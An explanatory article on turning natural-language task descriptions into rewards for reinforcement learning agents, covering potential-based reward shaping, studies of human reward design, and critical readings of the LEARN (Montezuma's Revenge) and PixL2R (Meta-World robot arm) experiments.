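# Natural-language task descriptions as rewards for reinforcement learning agents

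## What a reward is and why it is hard to write

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, such as a video game or a robot's workspace, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Somebody has to write the rule that calculates the reward, usually as a formula or code that uses positions, distances and contacts. Most people who can say in one sentence what a robot should do cannot write that rule.

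Researchers have therefore tried to compute rewards from task descriptions. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) did this for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, with instructions that crowd workers typed. Later systems use language models, or models that relate images and video to text. A reward computed from a description is a language-derived reward. Its usefulness depends on what rewards do and where people go wrong when writing them.

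### Agent, policy and return

A cleaning robot has to drive back to its charging dock. The program that controls it is the agent. At each step, the agent observes its state (where the robot is and what its sensors register) and chooses an action, such as driving one cell forward. It chooses according to its policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. One attempt at the task is an episode, which starts with the robot somewhere in the flat and ends when the robot docks, fails for good or runs out of time. The sequence of states and actions in an episode is a trajectory.

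The reward function gives a number $r_t$ for each step $t$. What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of these numbers over the episode. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step that comes before it:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 for docking contributes about 0.91 to the return if it arrives on the tenth step and about 0.37 if it arrives on the hundredth. A short route therefore beats a long one even though the reward function has no term for speed. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return. Many bad reward functions come from forgetting that the sum determines which policy is optimal.

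### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward for the cleaning robot is 1 when it docks and 0 at every other step. A reward that the agent gets only on completing the task is called sparse. It is easy to state and close to what the robot's owner means. In most experiments it also serves as the task reward, which an expert has built into the environment to define success. But every trajectory scores zero until the robot happens to hit the dock, so until then the agent has no basis for preferring one way of driving to another. In a flat with several rooms, the robot may take a very long time to reach the dock by chance.

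A dense reward gives a number at most or all steps and reflects progress. For a robot that has to reach a dock, the reward could be the negative of its distance to the dock, and the agent could start learning from it immediately. But straight-line distance ignores walls, so a robot in the next room could score well by pressing against the wall behind the dock. The designer can instead measure the length of the route the robot would have to travel, which requires a map, and may then want to add a penalty for collisions, which must be weighted against the distance. Each fix requires another decision by someone who can program.

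Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2020), in *PixL2R*, describe this as a trade-off between how easily a person can design a reward and how easily an agent can learn from it. In 16 of their 39 scenarios with a simulated robot arm, a hand-designed dense reward led to significantly more successes within 500,000 steps than a sparse one. They presume the other scenarios were either simple enough for the sparse reward or too hard for both, which suggests that a dense reward helps most on tasks of medium difficulty.

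Sample efficiency is how few steps in the environment an agent needs to reach a given performance. It matters because a real robot takes steps in real time and wears out. The simplest way to compare two rewards is to train an agent with each for a fixed number of steps and count the successful episodes. Another way is to fix a score and count the steps each agent needs to reach it. A third is to plot successes against steps and measure the area under this learning curve, which favours the agent that improved early, even if the other caught up by the end.

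These measures can give very different impressions of the same two runs. Suppose one robot learns to dock at step 400,000 and then succeeds steadily, while another learns at step 450,000 and succeeds at the same rate. At step 500,000, the first has twice as many successes, though the second learned to dock only 50,000 steps later. None of the three measures describes the finished policy, which researchers have to test separately with learning switched off.

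### Shaping a reward without changing the task

In reward shaping, the designer keeps the task reward and adds smaller, intermediate rewards so that the agent learns faster. The agent may then collect the intermediate rewards without completing the task.

Put the dock 10 cells from the robot, make docking worth 1, leave out discounting and let an episode last at most 200 steps. Now add a bonus of 0.1 for every step that brings the robot nearer, with no penalty for stepping back. A robot that drives straight to the dock earns ten bonuses and the docking reward, 2 in all. A robot that paces to and fro between two cells moves nearer on every second step, 100 times in the episode, and earns 10 without ever docking. (An agent that can keep count of the steps does better still by pacing for 190 of them and then driving home, for 11.5.)

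This has happened outside toy examples. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm on teaching an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The slides present the standard remedy, which comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is a rough estimate of how good the state is. The shaping reward for a step from $s$ to the next state $s'$ is then the change in potential, with the discount applied:

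$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the cleaning robot, let the potential be −0.1 times the distance to the dock. Without discounting, a step nearer now adds 0.1 and a step back subtracts 0.1, so pacing back and forth earns no net reward.

That this works for any potential follows from adding up the shaping rewards over an episode of $N$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

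The sum telescopes, because the potential of every state between the first and the last is added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves. Two terms remain. One is $\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. If the other, the final term, is zero, shaping shifts the return of every trajectory from that start by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer can assume something more about the environment.

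The potential of the state where an episode ends can change which outcome the agent prefers. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits. One has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with potential zero, the shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the exit with no task reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, as it does in practically all applications. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, even if it ends only because time has run out. States the agent only passes through keep their ordinary potential.

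With that condition, the cleaning robot starts at a potential of −1 and always finishes at 0, so every route earns the same extra 1. Driving straight to the dock now yields 2 and pacing yields 1, and the difference is still the docking reward, as it was before shaping. The pacing robot gets most of its extra reward at step 200, when time runs out and the potential jumps from −0.9 to 0, but this doesn't change the ranking. Programmers have to set the final potential to 0 deliberately because many potentials, as Grześ notes, are non-zero in every state.

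The guarantee covers which policy is best, not how fast the agent finds it. Ng and colleagues reported substantial reductions in learning time, including in a test on a grid with the start and goal in opposite corners, where the potential was only a rough estimate of the number of steps left. Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial estimates already include the potential. The gain from shaping therefore depends on where the estimates would otherwise have started, which has nothing to do with the task.

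Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show how much an agent's initial value estimates can affect shaping. They trained an agent to cross a 25 by 25 grid, using the true value of each state under the best policy as the potential, which is near-ideal guidance. When every estimate started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. When the estimates started at 0, it converged quickly but took a long time to settle. Starting them at 0.01 fixed the slow settling as well.

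Under this potential, every optimal action has a shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative one. If the agent's estimates start at 1, each action it tries does worse than estimated, so it goes on to try all the others. If they start at −1, the first mediocre action it tries looks better than anything untried, so the agent keeps repeating it.

Potentials that vary smoothly have a second problem. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a rise in potential from 0.500 to 0.504 produces a shaping reward of about −0.001, which slightly penalizes a small improvement. A potential that rises slowly as the agent makes progress can therefore discourage individual steps in the right direction, even though the best policy over the whole episode is unchanged.

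### How trained people write rewards

Potential-based shaping protects a task reward that is already right, but it does not help anyone write one, and it requires a sensible potential. In practice, people mostly design rewards by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function this way. An earlier review, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), found the same in all eight publications that described their design process. In each case, the researchers wrote a weighted sum and adjusted the weights or the terms until the learned policy satisfied them.

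Booth and colleagues watched 30 people tinker in this way for an hour each. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth; 17 were doctoral students and 7 were advanced undergraduates. The task was a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and must spend as few of them hungry as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and they wrote a reward function of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each participant received $40, and those whose agents finished in the top ten received another $10.

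A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, regardless of thirst, was correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants added shaping.

The researchers then computed the best policy under each submitted reward function and compared its score with that of the best policy under the correct reward. When food and water lay in adjacent corners, 83% of the submissions passed, but 47% passed when the two lay in opposite corners. So more than half of the participants had written a reward whose best policy did not produce the behaviour they wanted in at least some layouts.

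One participant set the reward to 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they judged best, and to −1 for being both, which they judged worst. They considered thirst worse than hunger, so they chose −0.35 for thirst alone and 0.3 for hunger alone. Each judgement sounds reasonable, but under these numbers the best policy was to stand at the water and drink for ever, earning 0.3 at every step while staying hungry. This is the same fault as in the pacing robot. The participant had rated how good each situation was, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards. Some 83% of the participants reasoned this way, and only 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate. This matters for language-derived rewards because a model that scores how well the current scene fits a description also rates situations one at a time.

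The study also found a problem that Booth and colleagues call overfitting, in which a reward function suits one learning algorithm and fails with others. Of 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 had tried but not submitted a function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computational test, Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 reward functions for the same game and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1. A hand-tuned reward function may therefore work well only because of the set-up in which it was tuned, which also makes it an unreliable baseline for new methods.

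One game and a single hour are not much to generalise from, and almost all of the "experts" were students. A professional with several weeks would catch some of these errors. But the game was tiny, its true measure of success was known, and the participants had only four numbers to set, and real tasks are harder in all three respects.

The gap between adjacent and opposite corners also fits an older explanation. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued that designers write a reward with particular training scenarios in mind, and that the same reward can produce unwanted behaviour in scenarios they did not think of. They proposed treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, not as the definition of it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes checking a reward function by measuring how closely its ranking of trajectories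 agrees with a person's.

### Descriptions in place of formulas

If trained people struggle to write a reward formula, a non-expert (someone who knows what the agent should do but cannot program or design rewards) has little chance. A popular alternative is for the person to demonstrate the task and the agent to learn from the demonstrations. For a robot, that means steering it by remote control or moving its arm by hand through the whole motion. Goyal and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, call this difficult and time-consuming, particularly for non-experts. They offer this as motivation and did not test it, but it is plausible, because a person can know what a finished job looks like and still be clumsy at driving a mechanical arm.

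Describing a task in a sentence takes far less effort than writing a reward function by hand, but something still has to convert that sentence into a number. Four questions help show how much of the expert's work a given system removes.

1. What does the person write? It may be a single phrase that names the goal, or instructions for every stage, or a series of corrections after watching the agent fail.
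2. What must an expert still supply? Candidates include the task reward, labelled examples that link trajectories to words, program code that exposes the positions of objects, and the weight of the language-derived reward against everything else.
3. Does the language-derived reward add to the task reward or replace it? If it adds to it as a potential, with the condition at the end of the episode in place, a misread sentence can slow the agent down but cannot change which policy is best. If it replaces the task reward, the misreading becomes the task.
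4. How much did it help where the existing reward was sparse, and how much where it was dense? To beat a sparse reward, a system need only give better guidance than none. A well-made dense reward already contains an expert's knowledge of the task, so an improvement on it is much stronger evidence that the description contributed something.

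## Rewards from matching actions to instructions in Montezuma's Revenge

In early systems that turned commands into rewards, a programmer decided in advance what form a reward could take. MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015), in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, trained their system on English commands paired with demonstrations. Existing robots translated commands directly into sequences of actions that often failed in new situations. A reward doesn't specify which actions to take, so the same command also worked in new environments and on a robot with different actions. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs*, a later paper on robot commands, describes the method as machine translation into logical formulas.

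*Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision* (Williams, Gopalan and colleagues, 2018) turns each command into a logical test of the final state. "Go to the chair" becomes a test of whether the agent is near the chair, and the reward is 1 in any state that passes and 0 elsewhere. The researchers programmed the tests for object types, colours and four spatial relations, and the system learned how sentences combine them. When they told a robot to get to the right of a block, they expected it to drive round the block, but it moved the block instead because that was the shorter way to pass the test. A test of final states also cannot express a command such as "walk carefully along the river".

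In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained a reward model from examples to distinguish instructions paired with correct goal states from instructions paired with states the agent had reached. The agent earned 1 in each state that the model rated above 0.5. Training treated the agent's states as failures, but more of them were really successes as the agent improved, so the researchers left out the 75% that the model scored highest. In a small grid world with 990 instructions about the positions of coloured blocks, the agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes with no programmed reward. But the best results required more than 100,000 example pairs, and most of the instructions were in a formal language, not English.

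Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017), in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, had already used English instructions in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an explorer climbs and jumps through rooms of ladders, ropes and skulls. The game's reward is very sparse because the player scores nothing until getting the first key. A standard agent still scored zero after more than 200 million frames. Kaplan and colleagues gave their agent a list of instructions, such as "Climb down the ladder", and a small bonus for completing each one, and it reached 3,500 points. However, the instructions came from a fixed list, and the researchers labelled the training frames using code they had written to locate objects on the screen.

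### From joystick actions to a reward

In 2019, Goyal and colleagues used the same game but let people phrase the instructions freely. Their system, LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network), scores how well the agent's actions so far fit an instruction and rewards the agent when the score rises.

For training data, the researchers cut 2,708 three-second clips from 20 recordings of people playing the game. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, what they would tell a friend to get them to play as in the clip. Three workers described each clip, and each worker described six clips. The researchers discarded all six of a worker's descriptions if any was a generic remark ("Good game!") or if they were all much alike. That left 6,870 descriptions, including "go left", "climbling down the ladder" and "wait", which the researchers neither corrected nor checked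 against the clips.

LEARN's input is an action-frequency vector, which lists the share of steps on which the player took each of the game's 18 actions. It does not use the images in the clips. In their slides, Goyal and colleagues use the instruction "Jump over the skull while going to the left". Seven steps of left, left, left, jump, left, left, left give a vector with 0.86 for left, 0.14 for jump and zero for everything else, which should fit the instruction well. Three steps right, two up and two left should fit it badly.

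For a positive training pair, the researchers took the vector from a random stretch of a clip and the description of that clip. For a negative pair, they either swapped in a random description from elsewhere in the data or replaced the vector with a randomly generated one. They trained a neural network on 160,000 such pairs from 14 of the 24 rooms in the game's first level and kept the other ten rooms for validation and testing. Given a vector and a sentence, the network outputs the probability $p_R$ that they are RELATED and the probability $p_U$ that they are UNRELATED, which add up to 1.

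When an agent then learns a task, the instruction stays the same and the vector $f_t$ covers all its actions since the episode began. The potential is the difference between the two probabilities, and the language-derived reward is the discounted change in it, as in potential-based shaping:

$$\phi(f_t) = p_R(f_t) - p_U(f_t), \qquad R_{\text{lang}} = \gamma\,\phi(f_t) - \phi(f_{t-1})$$

Suppose the agent steps left and $p_R$ rises from 0.6 to 0.7. Then $p_U$ falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and the potential goes from 0.2 to 0.4. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward is $0.99 \times 0.4 - 0.2 = 0.196$. If the next action takes $p_R$ back to 0.6, the reward is $0.99 \times 0.2 - 0.4 = -0.202$, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth. The agent receives this reward, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, in addition to the task reward.

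The standard theorem requires the potential to depend on the state of the game, but this potential depends on the agent's past actions. Goyal and colleagues therefore count the record of past actions as part of the state, and they prove that a policy that was optimal without the language-derived reward is still optimal with it. However, their formula does not set the potential to zero at the end of an episode, which Grześ showed to be necessary. For example, without discounting, one episode might reach the goal with a final potential of −1 while another from the same start fails with a final potential of 1. The first earns $1 - \lambda$ and the second earns $\lambda$, apart from a shared constant. If the weight $\lambda$ is above one half, the agent would do better to take the actions in the instruction than to reach the goal. These are the most extreme values possible, so the flaw may never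 have mattered in practice.

### Results on fifteen tasks

The researchers set up 15 tasks in which the agent had to get from a fixed starting point to a fixed goal past some of the game's objects. The task reward was sparse, with 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. For each task, the researchers also produced a reference trajectory that solved it, and three Mechanical Turk workers described that trajectory. The agent never had access to it. The workers could watch the solution they were describing, which is easier than explaining how to do something nobody has done yet.

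Each agent trained for 500,000 steps. Each task had ten runs with the task reward alone and thirty with the language-derived reward added, ten for each of its three descriptions. The researchers chose $\lambda$ and the type of language encoder for each task by testing the options on the other 14 tasks.

Agents trained with the task reward alone averaged 903 successful episodes. Agents that also received the language-based reward averaged 1,529, and reached 903 after 358,464 steps. Goyal and colleagues describe this as 60% more successes, but the increase calculated from their totals is 69%.

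Either percentage is a poor guide to a typical task, because the average covers tasks of very different difficulty. Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023), in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reused the same 15 tasks and gave approximate figures for two of them. On task 4, climbing down a ladder, agents reached nearly 12,000 successes with LEARN and about 6,000 without it. On task 6, going left under some skulls and then down a ladder, agents with LEARN reached fewer than 100. If those figures are right, task 4 alone accounts for about 400 of the average gain of 626, or nearly two thirds.

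The task-by-task comparisons are therefore better evidence. The language-derived reward significantly sped up learning on 11 tasks, slowed it on 1 and made no significant difference on 3, as measured by the area under the learning curve. The researchers also tested the finished policies for another 10,000 steps with learning switched off. Policies trained with language were significantly better on 8 tasks and not significantly different on the other 7. These differences are consistent with the proof that the optimal policy stays the same, because many of the agents were still far from optimal after 500,000 steps.

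### What the network took from the words

An extra reward might help for reasons unrelated to the instruction, for instance by favouring any steady movement over jittering on the spot. Runs with a deliberately wrong description would have tested this directly, but the experiment only compared language with no language. However, the researchers measured how the share of each action correlated with the network's score during training. A positive number in this table means that the score tended to be higher when the agent had used the action more.

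| Task | Description | Left | Right | Down | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | climb down the ladder | −0.55 | −0.61 | 0.07 | −0.58 |
| 6 | go to the left and then go down the ladder | 0.28 | −0.31 | 0.36 | −0.26 |
| 6 | move to the left and go under the skulls | 0.27 | −0.48 | −0.63 | −0.25 |
| 14 | Jump once then down | 0.51 | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 14 | go down the rope and to the bottom | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

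The network received actions only as numbers from 0 to 17, so it had to learn from the data which number meant "left". For the ladder in task 4, it learned the matching action mainly by elimination. The correlation for "down" is barely above zero, but the correlations for all other actions are strongly negative, so the agent lost reward for doing anything else.

Task 6 comes close to providing the missing check on whether the words matter. The agent learned significantly faster with the two descriptions that mention going down the ladder. The third worker's description left the ladder out. With that description, the network penalized going down, which the task required, and the agent learned no faster than it did without language. Since the task and the network were the same, the wording mattered at least here, and the benefit depended on which worker wrote the instruction.

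Task 14 was the only task on which language slowed learning. Its descriptions mention jumping once and going down, but the score went up when the agent moved left and, for one description, also when it moved right. Goyal and colleagues found that the network had trouble with "jump" in general. They suggest this is because players usually jump while moving sideways, and because people use the same word for jumping on the spot, to the left and to the right, which are three separate actions in the game. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) later reported that, in the same game, wrongly given rewards do more damage than missing ones.

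Random errors seem to matter less than consistent ones. On task 8, the agent still beat the baseline when the researchers added a lot of random noise to the potential. This is only one task, but the result makes sense because random errors don't keep pushing the agent in the same direction, as a misread "jump" does in every episode.

### Instructions as hints

LEARN does not detect whether there is a skull to jump over, so it gives the same score to a jump over a skull and a jump in an empty corridor. It links "avoid the skulls" only to the actions that players tended to take when workers wrote such instructions. Goyal and colleagues think LEARN works anyway because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction. For example, a player who reaches a ladder can do little except climb it.

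The vector also discards the order of the actions, so going left and then down produces the same vector as going down and then left. And because each share is an average over the whole episode, the score changes more slowly as the episode goes on. After 200 steps, one more action changes any share by at most half a percentage point, so an agent that has finished the first half of an instruction gets only a weak signal to begin the second.

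Cao and colleagues tried to fix the first two faults by replacing the action frequencies with a sequence of 15 images from each clip. Average successes rose from about 1,500 to about 1,760. Again, roughly half of the increase came from the ladder in task 4, where successes rose to 14,000. Yet their network was worse at telling matching descriptions from wrong ones: it got 67% correct, against about 82% for LEARN. The two figures may not be comparable. Cao and colleagues took every wrong description from another part of the same recording, while some of LEARN's negative pairs contained random vectors, which are presumably easier to reject. Still, accuracy on labelled pairs may be a poor predictor of how useful a reward is.

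A robot arm's movements vary continuously, so there is no list of actions to count. The same group's next system therefore used camera images instead.

It is also unclear how well LEARN would work in other environments. The test rooms were new to the network, but they contained the same kinds of objects as the training rooms, and each task always began and ended in the same place. Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021), in *ELLA*, argue that tests with such a fixed layout reveal little about generalisation. In BabyAI, a grid world that places objects at random, they compared LEARN with their own method, which rewards an agent for completing simpler instructions on the way to a harder one. Their agents learned faster than those with LEARN on most of the six sets of tasks, though with only three runs per method. They also regard their data requirement as lighter, because their method learns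 from examples of finished states, while LEARN needs full demonstrations. However, they still used 15,000 labelled examples for each type of simple instruction.

The workers who wrote the instructions for LEARN needed no technical knowledge, but the researchers had to supply the recordings, the matched descriptions, the weight $\lambda$ and a program that detected when the agent had reached the goal. That program alone defined success, so a worker's instruction could make the goal easier or harder to find but could not change it.

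Goyal and colleagues tested these hints only with a sparse task reward. The nearest evidence for a dense reward is a preliminary experiment by Kaplan and colleagues in Breakout, which rewards the player for every brick the ball breaks. Instead of giving an instruction, they programmed a bonus for keeping the paddle under the ball and a penalty for losing a life. Early in training, the agent with these extras scored more than three times as much as one without them. After three times as much training the two were level, and later the agent with the extras did worse. Kaplan and colleagues note that Breakout's own reward was already dense enough to learn from quickly, and that staying under the ball helps less once the ball moves faster than the paddle. Their bonus was also not potential-based, so it could keep rewarding the agent for staying under the ball after that had stopped being useful.

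## Rewards from camera images and descriptions for a robot arm

PixL2R (Pixels and Language to Reward) scores how well camera footage of a robot matches a description of its task. Goyal and colleagues tested it in Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm opens windows, turns taps and presses buttons. At each step, the agent chooses three numbers that move the gripper and a fourth that sets its force.

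Meta-World comes with a hand-written dense reward for every task, so the researchers could add the same language-derived reward to either a sparse or a dense task reward, whereas LEARN's tests used only a sparse one. Standard Meta-World scenes contain one object, but the researchers put several on the table in many of theirs, so that a description such as "push the green button" also tells the agent which object to use. With only a sparse reward, an agent might have to try every object before finding the right one.

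### What the workers watched and wrote

The researchers chose 13 tasks with nine objects, some of which allow two tasks, such as turning a tap clockwise or anticlockwise. For each task they generated 100 scenes with the objects in random places, 1,300 in all. For each scene they trained a separate policy with Meta-World's dense reward and recorded one video of the policy completing the task. The median video has 131 frames.

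Workers on Mechanical Turk first had to pick the right description of a sample video from four options. Those who passed described five videos, each of a different task. Most mentioned only the object the robot handled, so a description of one scene also fitted the other 99 scenes of the same task. That is why 520 descriptions, about 40 per task, were enough for 1,300 scenes. The descriptions contain 264 different words.

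Many descriptions are terse, and some are of little use without the video. "Rotate the object" doesn't identify which object to rotate when several are on the table. "Push the green button" describes one task and "push in the green button" a different one, which another worker called "Turn on the coffee maker". One task has both "Open the door" and "Close the door" as descriptions, so at least one is wrong. "Rotate the lever anticlockwise" and "Turn the faucet to the right" also describe a single task, and they agree only if the handle points towards the viewer.

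The simulated objects are crude, which was part of the trouble. The researchers showed workers pictures of the real objects the models represented, but one worker still described a toaster as a "red box". The researchers removed clearly bad descriptions with simple checks, such as word count, but these checks cannot detect a sentence with the wrong meaning.

### From camera images to a reward

PixL2R uses three cameras because the arm can hide an object from one camera, and two different positions can look alike from a single angle. For each camera, a convolutional network (a neural network for images) turns every frame into a list of numbers. The system joins the three lists for each moment and passes the resulting sequence to an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence in order and keeps a running summary. Another LSTM summarises the words of the description. A few more layers combine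 the two summaries into a score between −1 and 1.

A positive training example pairs a video with a description of its task. Negative examples, which pair a video with a wrong description, are harder to choose. If the robot presses a button in a scene that also contains a window, a wrong description drawn at random from the other tasks would usually mention something that isn't there, such as a toaster. The network could then answer correctly by checking whether that object was in the picture, and its score would not depend on what the robot did.

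Goyal and colleagues therefore drew the wrong description from a task for another object in the same scene, such as "open the window". Both objects are visible, so the network has to use information about which one the robot is handling. If a scene contained only one object, they drew the description from any of the other 12 tasks.

This choice teaches the network a lot about objects but much less about directions of movement. In a scene with several objects, a video of a window opening is never paired with "close the window" as the wrong description, because both phrases concern the same object. That pairing can occur only in single-object scenes, and only if it is drawn at random. The videos also all show successful attempts, so no training example shows a gripper that reaches the right button but fails to press it.

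An agent needs a score during the episode and not just at the end, so the researchers trained the network on videos cut off at random points. After a few frames, the arm may have barely moved, and it may be impossible to tell which object it is heading for. Their preliminary experiments suggested that a network forced to answer RELATED or UNRELATED learned worse because of such cases. They switched to a target that grows with the length of the clip:

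$$y = s \cdot \frac{l}{L}$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the description matches and −1 if it does not, $L$ is the number of frames in the full video and $l$ is the number up to the cut. For a 120-frame video cut after 30 frames, the target is 0.25 with a matching description and −0.25 with a wrong one. Training minimises the squared error, so mistaking a matching description for a wrong one is penalised less early in the video than at the end. After 30 frames, an output of −0.25 when the target is 0.25 gives a squared error of $0.5^2 = 0.25$, while at the end of the video an output of −1 when the target is 1 gives a squared error of 4.

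While an agent learns a task, it receives the task reward plus a potential-based shaping reward that uses the score as its potential, as in LEARN.

### Results in sixteen scenes

For testing, the researchers set aside three scenes and three descriptions per task. The network had not trained on these layouts or wordings, but it had trained on all 13 tasks. Each agent learned for 500,000 steps, in episodes of at most 500 steps.

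They first tested the sparse and dense rewards without language in all 39 test scenes, and kept only the 16 in which the dense reward led to significantly more successes than the sparse one. They then trained 15 agents in each of these scenes with the language-derived reward, five for each description.

Adding the language-derived reward to the sparse reward significantly increased the number of successful episodes (p = 0.007). Adding it to the dense reward raised the mean from 79.4 to 126.9, an increase of 60% (p = 0.034). The researchers rescaled the counts within each scene before testing for significance, so one easy scene could not dominate these p-values the way the ladder task dominated LEARN's average.

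The absolute success rates are low. A run of 500,000 steps contains at least 1,000 episodes, so the average success rate over all of training rose from at most 8% to at most 13%. These averages include failures from before an agent learned the task.

Goyal and colleagues kept only 16 of 39 scenes, which also narrows their claim. They did not test language in scenes easy enough to learn from a sparse reward, where it might only hurt performance, as it did on one of LEARN's tasks. They also did not test it in scenes too hard to learn even from the dense reward, where a useful hint would help most.

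The selection of scenes may have biased the two comparisons in opposite directions. A scene was more likely to qualify if, by chance, its sparse runs went badly and its dense runs went well. If the same runs were also the baselines, as the paper suggests, the sparse baseline looks worse than it should and the dense baseline looks better. In this respect, the improvement over the dense reward is more trustworthy, despite its weaker p-value.

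### What the score depended on

The researchers then removed or changed one part of the system at a time. They ran all these variants with the dense reward.

| Reward | Mean successful episodes | p-value against dense alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dense alone | 79.4 | – |
| Dense + PixL2R | 126.9 | 0.034 |
| Word order discarded | 138.3 | 0.0004 |
| Only the latest frame | 133.5 | 0.011 |
| Frame order discarded | 78.4 | 0.96 |
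| One camera | 100.4 | 0.38 |
| RELATED/UNRELATED target | 102.0 | 0.64 |

Discarding word order did not hurt performance. With descriptions this short and only 13 tasks, words such as "window" and "open" are usually enough to identify the task. The result may not hold for longer instructions, in which order can change the meaning.

Discarding the order of the frames removed the whole gain, perhaps because that variant averages all the frames so far. Late in an episode, a new frame hardly changes the average, just as one more action hardly changed LEARN's action frequencies. The latest frame on its own shows clearly how far the window has opened. Goyal and colleagues explain the result differently, saying that an unordered set of frames does not reveal which way the robot is moving. That seems less likely, because a single frame doesn't reveal the direction either, and the variant with only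 the latest frame did well.

The variants that did well should not be ranked against one another. The table contains six tests against the same baseline, so a strict correction would divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by six and require a p-value below 0.0083. Only the variant without word order meets that threshold, and the main system does not. Still, three closely related variants each improved on the dense reward by more than half, which makes it less likely that the gains are due to chance alone.

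The researchers also measured how strongly each word affected the network's error. In "push the green button", "green" and "button" had about twice the influence of "push". In "open the window" and "turn on the faucet", the verbs mattered nearly as much as the nouns, or more. The researchers point out that the verb is informative for windows and taps because they allow two opposite actions, while a button can only be pushed in. The network was therefore sensitive to the verb even though its negative examples seldom contrasted opposite directions, but this doesn't show that it got the direction right. Training an agent to open a window with the description "close the window" would have tested this, but the researchers report no runs with deliberately wrong descriptions.

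### Why language improved on a hand-designed reward

Goyal and colleagues suggest that Meta-World's dense rewards were badly tuned. They propose that designers could write a rough dense reward and use a language-derived reward to improve it.

The benchmark's history gives this some support. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers originally wrote one reward function, for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, and adapted it to the other tasks by removing steps. For some of the benchmark's 50 tasks, no amount of training with these functions would produce a policy with a high success rate. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) reports that the developers rewrote many of the functions after users reported problems. With the new functions, PPO, the learning algorithm that Goyal and colleagues used, reaches a success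 rate of roughly 90% in at least 45 of the 50 tasks within 20 million steps.

The 13 tasks in the PixL2R experiment cannot have been among the worst, though, because every training video came from a policy that had learned from the hand-written reward and completed its task. Few successes in 500,000 steps are also weak evidence of a bad reward, since that is one fortieth of 20 million steps.

Another possible explanation is that the videos show finished solutions, so PixL2R's score contains information about what a successful attempt looks like at each stage. An agent with only the dense reward has to discover this for itself. The dense reward already directs the agent to the right object, so the description only selects which of the 13 learned patterns of progress to apply. A task number might have done this just as well, but Goyal and colleagues did not try one.

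Both explanations could be partly right. Repeating the experiment with the rewritten rewards would help to distinguish them. If the gain disappeared, the old rewards probably caused it, but if it persisted, the videos would be the more likely cause.

In this experiment, an expert had to write a dense reward for every task before there were any videos to describe. Goyal and colleagues note that human demonstrations could replace these videos, but language was supposed to spare people the effort of collecting demonstrations. People can reuse PixL2R in many later scenes without repeating this work, as long as the scenes contain familiar objects and the descriptions use familiar words.

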